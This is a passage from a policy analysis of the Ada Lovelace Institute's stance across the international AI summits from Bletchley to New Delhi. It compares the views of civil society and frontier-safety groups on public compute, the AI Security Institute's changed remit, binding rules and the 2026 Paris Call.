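The Institute had examined how public money for AI can end up with the largest companies. Three days before the summit, it published *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study of public compute, which is computing power that governments fund for chosen groups of users. The study is based on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts about programmes in Canada, the European Union, India, Britain and the United States, and on two discussions with academics and civil society groups. The Mozilla Foundation, which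 campaigns for publicly minded AI, supported the work.

Davies and Vipra sorted the programmes into four families.

| Type of public compute | Example | What it does well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose state supercomputers | US Department of Energy machines | Serve many sciences, including weather forecasting | Spreading money too thinly |
| State computers built for AI | Britain's AI Research Resource | Support AI research, including on safety | Strengthening monopolies if competition policy does not change too |
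| Networks of smaller centres | Data centres run by Chinese cities | Support domestic suppliers | Nobody has tried it at very large scale |
| Vouchers and subsidies | Part of the IndiaAI programme | Use data centres that already exist | Subsidising dominant companies |

Vouchers show the difficulty most clearly. Suppose a government gives a university laboratory a voucher to train a model that reads medical scans. The laboratory spends it on a commercial cloud service, probably one run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The researchers get their model, but the public money goes to a company that already dominates the market. When the voucher runs out, the government owns no new computers, and the laboratory's data and software may be set up for that company's system, which would make switching providers expensive.

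Vouchers also have advantages. A government can start a scheme without building anything, and it does not have to guess which chips researchers will want in five years, which is easy to get wrong. Some interviewees thought Britain had guessed wrong with ARCHER2, a national supercomputer built entirely from general-purpose processors that are poorly suited to AI research. Most researchers and start-ups need only a small group of AI chips, which a voucher can cover.

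State-owned machines do not solve the problem either. Most AI chips come from Nvidia, so a government that builds its own data centre still pays a dominant supplier. Davies and Vipra therefore wanted governments to attach conditions to public compute, such as requiring users to publish their findings and share the models they train. They also recommended independent bodies to protect decisions from industry lobbying, and competition rules to make it easier to switch between suppliers. They admitted that public compute alone could not break up a concentrated market.

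The study also shows little agreement on what "public" meant. Mozilla's definition of public AI requires open resources and a focus on neglected needs. The think tank Common Wealth wants the public to own AI itself. Current AI could take Google's money and still meet Mozilla's definition, but not Common Wealth's.

### From AI safety to AI security

Three days after the summit, on 14 February, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The AISI would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

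Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute called quick action against criminals "laudable" and national security an essential duty of government, but he was "deeply concerned" that the AISI had dropped bias from its work altogether. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that he cited the international scientific report's finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI, and said he could not tell whether anyone still had a plan to deal with them.

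In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said that the new name reflected the priorities the AISI's staff had always had. This is hard to reconcile with the record. Although the AISI may well have spent most of its time on weapons and cybercrime, Rishi Sunak had asked it to study "all the risks", including social harms such as bias and misinformation, and it had invited applications for research grants on these subjects.

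The government gave a fuller answer on 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was handling bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. The AISI had agreements with developers that let it test some models before release, but neither of the programmes Kyle named gave officials comparable access to look for bias.

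In the letter, Kyle also corrected the impression, reported by Meyer, that the AISI no longer seemed concerned with AI escaping human control. He told Onwurah that the country could not afford to ignore risks from the models themselves or from the people who misuse them.

### Was the Institute consistent?

Critics could fairly say that the Institute contradicted itself in 2025 by regretting the loss of an approach to safety it had faulted at both earlier summits. At Bletchley it had joined a call for governments to regulate established harms "instead of narrowly focusing on ‘frontier’ models". Before the Seoul summit it argued that voluntary agreements were making matters worse. In Paris, governments paid less attention to frontier models and more to jobs, energy, inequality and market power, as the Institute had long wanted. Yet Marcus complained that they had not built on the earlier safety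 commitments, which were voluntary and mostly about frontier models.

Some other critics of the earlier summits welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green did so in *The Paris AI Summit*, although they thought the meeting was a missed opportunity overall. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* also welcomed the turn away from AI safety.

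Nobody has shown that the Institute's criticism influenced the French. Vance's dislike of regulation and the race for investment in data centres better explain why the summit moved away from frontier safety. Critics could also argue that groups like the Institute made frontier safety easier to dismiss, because a government that wants to drop a subject can cite respected researchers who repeatedly call it too narrow. Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

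In its defence, the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted AI safety to cover more since before the first summit. It had accepted voluntary commitments as a first step as long as laws followed, and its demands before Seoul would have given the AISI more power. Someone who wants a stronger safety regime can reasonably object when governments neglect the weak one they have without replacing it. The Paris summit widened the agenda, but for workers and the environment it mostly offered observatories, and it added no rules.

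The defence is convincing on the main question. The Institute was less consistent about voluntary commitments. If these were making matters worse in May 2024, it needed to explain why governments should have built on them nine months later. It could have said that the thresholds promised in Seoul differed from the companies' promises because governments had agreed to set them and could later have made them law. Marcus did not make this distinction in short comments to journalists.

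Birtwistle's objection to the AISI's new remit raises a similar difficulty, because the Institute also argues that laboratory tests cannot show whether a product is safe. That argument applies especially to bias. A hiring tool may treat applicants unfairly because of the data an employer feeds it, even if the underlying model did well in every test. By that reasoning, regulators who can inspect employers are better placed than the AISI to find bias. Birtwistle's objection is strongest where no such regulator has the staff or legal powers to carry out inspections.

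## How other groups read the same summits

Many organisations were unhappy with the Paris summit, but they disagreed with the Ada Lovelace Institute, and with each other, about what had gone wrong. Human rights and corporate accountability groups mostly blamed the power of large technology companies and a new hostility to regulation. Frontier safety researchers complained that governments had stopped discussing severe risks while models were quickly becoming more capable. A few observers liked the change of direction and cared more about the new public projects than about the declaration.

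### Who took part in Seoul

The day before the Seoul summit opened, six South Korean groups protested in a joint statement that the organisers had not invited civil society organisations critical of the Korean government's AI policies. The lawyers' association Minbyun issued the statement, *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범* (2024), in Korean and English. The groups also objected that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or who would take part. They welcomed international discussion of AI's risks, but wanted all countries to take part equally instead of leaving the rules to "an elite club of a few developed countries".

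The Korean groups also wanted binding rules at home. South Korea's science ministry had said it wanted to prevent the abuse of deepfakes, but it defended an AI bill without penalties, arguing that too much regulation might hold the industry back. The groups called this a contradiction. Three days earlier, the Institute had argued against relying on voluntary promises, but its argument was about testing, while the Korean groups were mainly concerned with who gets to write the rules.

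In the Seoul Declaration, governments affirmed "the importance of active multi-stakeholder collaboration" and promised to include a wide range of groups in discussions about AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported that trade unions and civil society groups had complained of being excluded from the Bletchley summit. The Korean critics were not invited to the meeting where governments made the Seoul promise.

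The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, criticised the results of the Seoul summit as well as the process. A month before the 2026 India summit, it argued that celebrating voluntary schemes can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. It also objected that the Seoul commitments covered only a narrow set of future risks from the most advanced systems. By contrast, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Bello, Xue and colleagues, counted the same commitments among the summits' early achievements.

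This disagreement depends partly on which harm each group considers most urgent. Even a non-binding promise to set a limit offers a little to someone who fears that a new model will help terrorists make a weapon, but it offers nothing to a warehouse worker whose employer uses AI to monitor every break.

### Rights groups: corporate power and deregulation

AI Now's two directors, Kak and Myers West, attended the Paris summit as delegates. They strongly supported France's attempt to build AI in the public interest, but expected it to fail unless governments also dealt with a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". They thought talk of a global arms race was pushing the public out of the discussion, and that industry and governments were setting the terms in private. They wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all, whereas governments mostly offered retraining.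 They also objected to the prominence of military AI on the agenda.

AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute hold similar views on market power. Both signed the communiqué after Bletchley, which warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI could concentrate power further (CDT, *Civil Society Communique*, 2023). Vipra, who co-wrote the Institute's study of public compute, had earlier written a study of computing power for AI Now with Myers West.

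Marcus's test for public-interest AI differs slightly from that of Kak and Myers West. Marcus wanted Current AI to have enough money and real independence. Even then, Kak and Myers West could be disappointed if the projects it funds have to rent computing power from Amazon or Microsoft. The Institute's own researchers had made much the same point about public compute, so this is a difference of emphasis.

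AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin and Zurich, also welcomed Current AI but disagreed with Marcus about the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp pointed out that the coalition's founding document contained no enforceable obligations. They said AlgorithmWatch generally did not take part in "window-dressing", and it joined a separate alliance of more than 100 civil society organisations. Their view fits the Institute's usual suspicion of voluntary promises better than Marcus's praise does.

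ARTICLE 19, a London organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, thought the summit rested on two doubtful assumptions: that AI is inherently good and that regulation holds back innovation. *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) warned that governments might compete to weaken their rules and that the European Union might enforce its AI Act less firmly. ARTICLE 19 also complained that the summit had concentrated on private companies and neglected public bodies that use AI in welfare, migration and policing. The Institute had raised similar cases from Britain before the Bletchley summit.

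ARTICLE 19 also uses vocabulary close to the Institute's. It called for "AI safety, grounded in human rights", whereas AI Now put "safety" in quotation marks when describing the first summit. ARTICLE 19 thought Paris had lost the urgency about risk that governments had shown at Bletchley. It called Bletchley the last AI summit and did not mention Seoul or the companies' promises there, so it did not make Marcus's complaint that those promises were not followed up.

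### Frontier safety groups: risks that governments stopped discussing

Four days before the Paris summit opened, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thanked President Macron for the "clear focus on Action". In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, it asked for independent experts to assess the risks of autonomous AI, for more international cooperation and for clear safety standards.

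Max Tegmark, the physicist who is president of the Future of Life Institute, told Pascale Davies of Euronews, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that the declaration was a step backwards and that its weakness had led countries not to sign. His account fits Britain's explanation for not signing, but not JD Vance's hostility to regulation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was harsher. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* quotes him as calling the silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

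In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but that the Paris organisers left any follow-up out of the programme. The organisers also sidelined the roughly 100 scientists behind the international report on AI risks. This account supports Marcus's complaint that governments had not built on earlier commitments, and it is more specific than anything she told journalists.

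Marcus thought Britain's refusal to sign damaged global governance, while Campos and Touzet thought it could mean that Britain was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Ministers dropped bias from the AISI's work that same week, so they were defending only the part of that legacy that most interested Campos and Touzet.

Frontier safety researchers disagreed on what to do next. Tegmark wanted the next summit to "reset the conversation". Campos and Touzet suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for public-interest uses. If that failed, they wanted a new forum, citing as a precedent the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power during the Cold War.

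Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought it would be a mistake to steer the India summit back towards safety. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he described companies presenting their safety frameworks in hotels around Paris because the main programme had no room for them. He said the organisers showed little interest in present harms either. But he expected that a summit that tried to cover extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth together would create tension between communities and produce weak agreements. He wanted separate channels for technical and security experts, focused tightly on the most advanced models, and thought the United States would find this easier to accept.

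This challenges the Institute's wide definition of AI safety. The Institute would reply that liability rules, testing and duties to report help against many harms at once. That works well in national law, because one parliament can cover biased hiring tools and dangerous models in the same bill, but less well in diplomacy, where dozens of governments must agree on a text. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that large groups of countries tend to settle for the smallest common denominator, "or even platitudes". For example, a government that would share information about AI-designed pathogens may refuse to sign anything about discrimination.

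### Supporters of the new direction

Mike Bracken, a co-founder of the consultancy Public Digital, called Paris a "much needed" reset. In Public Digital's *Reframing the AI debate*, he complained that governments had faced a choice between large American companies trying to shape the rules and campaigners warning of every possible risk. He thought the summit's most far-reaching result was the creation of new institutions such as Current AI and ROOST, which builds open-source online safety tools. He praised Britain's early work on safety but wanted safety pursued alongside growth and better public services. Bracken belonged to a group of technology advisers to Macron, so he was not a neutral observer.

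Bracken told Computer Weekly (*UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement*) that the events that matter are those that lead to "institutions, money, change and delivery". By that test, Paris has had limited success so far, because Current AI has started slowly. Marcus shared Bracken's hope for public alternatives to the large companies but, unlike him, she also thought the declaration itself mattered.

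Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software, supported part of the change. *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), written after the India summit, recalled that people at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a security risk. Opinion began to change in Paris, and by New Delhi open source had won wide recognition. Mozilla benefits from that recognition. But it also criticised misleading attacks on the EU's AI Act, and its complaint that governments were still avoiding market concentration puts it close to AI Now on competition.

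| Group | Harms that count as safety | Verdict on Paris | View of public-interest AI | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The whole range, from single failures to structural harms | Weak declaration, some useful projects | Good if independent and well funded | Binding law, with power to block unsafe products |
| AI Now | Distrusts the term; stresses jobs, surveillance, climate and military use | The arms race pushed the public aside | Will fail unless governments tackle market power | Enforceable rules and a decisive say for workers |
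| AlgorithmWatch | No definition; stresses environmental damage, poor working conditions and concentrated power | Missed opportunity | Welcomes Current AI | Smaller, targeted AI within environmental limits |
| ARTICLE 19 | Harms to human rights, including discrimination and misuse | Uncritical and deregulatory | Not part of its response | Rules based on human rights, with civil society involved |
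| Future of Life Institute | Mainly security threats and loss of control | A step backwards | Not part of its response | Independent risk assessment and international standards |
| Campos and Touzet | Misuse, accidents and loss of control | A setback for managing risk | Suits a separate summit track | A track or new forum for frontier AI |
| Public Digital | No definition; safety is one aim among several | A needed reset | The summit's main achievement | New public institutions and shared data |
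| Mozilla | Mostly present harms, such as bias and effects on jobs | A turning point for open source | Strong support, through open source | Government use of open source, and competition rules |

### The India summit

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that it had 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. For the first time, people could attend without an invitation, but civil society groups were excluded from the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. Alanoca and Okolo concluded that India had continued the move away from safety and governance that began in Paris.

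Mozilla disagreed that safety had disappeared, pointing out that participants talked about bias, language, online safety and jobs. The Institute also counts these as safety issues, but discussing them does not oblige anyone to prevent harm. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) objected to "soft governance instruments" and called for binding limits, including bans on technologies incompatible with human rights. Mozilla also observed that supporting regulation had become almost embarrassing in New Delhi. ARTICLE 19's warning about deregulation had proved largely accurate.

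The Institute used the summit to seek another route to binding rules. On 18 February it organised a panel on enforcing "red lines", AI uses or behaviours that governments would prohibit. IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* describes the aim as finding commitments governments could enforce. Marcus and her colleague Cam Rincon spoke alongside officials from Brazil and Switzerland. According to CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026), the speakers agreed that red lines should be measurable and that governments should keep working on them through the United Nations, even though a single treaty was a long way off.

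Red lines had so far been most popular with people worried about extreme risks. Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026), in *AI Governance from the South*, tried to widen the idea. They wrote their brief after a roundtable that the Institute, the think tank The Future Society and several groups from the Global South held on the same day. An ordinary red line might forbid using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Shobhit S. and Sanjay also wanted minimum conditions for labour, the environment and competition, so that a few companies' exclusive control of computing power could cross a red line.

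According to the roundtable brief, the growing emphasis on "AI safety" confined governments to technical and often speculative risks. The Institute helped to organise the roundtable but did not write the brief, and has itself kept the term and widened its meaning. In practice the two approaches would cover many of the same harms.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, 21 months after the Paris summit, Macron hosted a meeting about severe AI risks. It produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories named cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as priorities. This is good evidence for the frontier safety groups' view that the 2025 summit ignored something important.

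Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries, not including Britain, and ten companies. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected a narrow focus on advanced models to make American support easier to win, but this declaration's narrow focus was not enough to secure a signature.

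The Paris Call partly answers Marcus's complaint about neglected safety commitments, since its signatories cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use, which could help with accidents before a model goes on sale.

The Paris Call does less about accountability. Developers agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In the European Union that could mean the AI Act, but Britain has no such law for frontier models. Governments recognised a need for clear legal responsibility after large-scale damage but did not promise to legislate. The French safety group CeSIA said that the agreement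 lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk.

The Paris Call also covers only frontier models. It would not help a woman who loses her benefits because of a faulty government algorithm, or a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. It is a useful forum for frontier safety, but not for AI safety as the Institute defines it. The Institute does not seem to have commented publicly on the Call.

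### The United Nations and the meetings of 2027

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, including in November 2026. His proposal is closer to what Marcus's panel had discussed in New Delhi, because it would involve the UN and not just a few countries, but he can only ask governments to adopt it. The Institute does not appear to have responded publicly to the November appeal either.

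In *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab described plans for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva that July, and asked whether the promises made in India would influence it or prove largely ceremonial. The official summit series also moves to Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo want its organisers to involve civil society in setting the agenda and to help people who cannot afford the trip, much as the Korean groups had asked for equal participation in 2024.

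Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) suggests using several smaller venues, including meetings led by scientists, where rival countries may find it easier to build trust. That could suit frontier safety, where governments need technical agreement on how to measure a danger. It would suit the Institute less well if these meetings brought back the narrow guest lists that civil society complained about at Bletchley and Seoul.

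Britain will chair the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a global code covering its benefits and risks, as Breese reported. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use the position to secure guardrails against loss of control, but argues that it needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so they will at least be part of the discussions. A broader code could come closer to the Institute's idea of safety, but it would also give each government more reasons to object.
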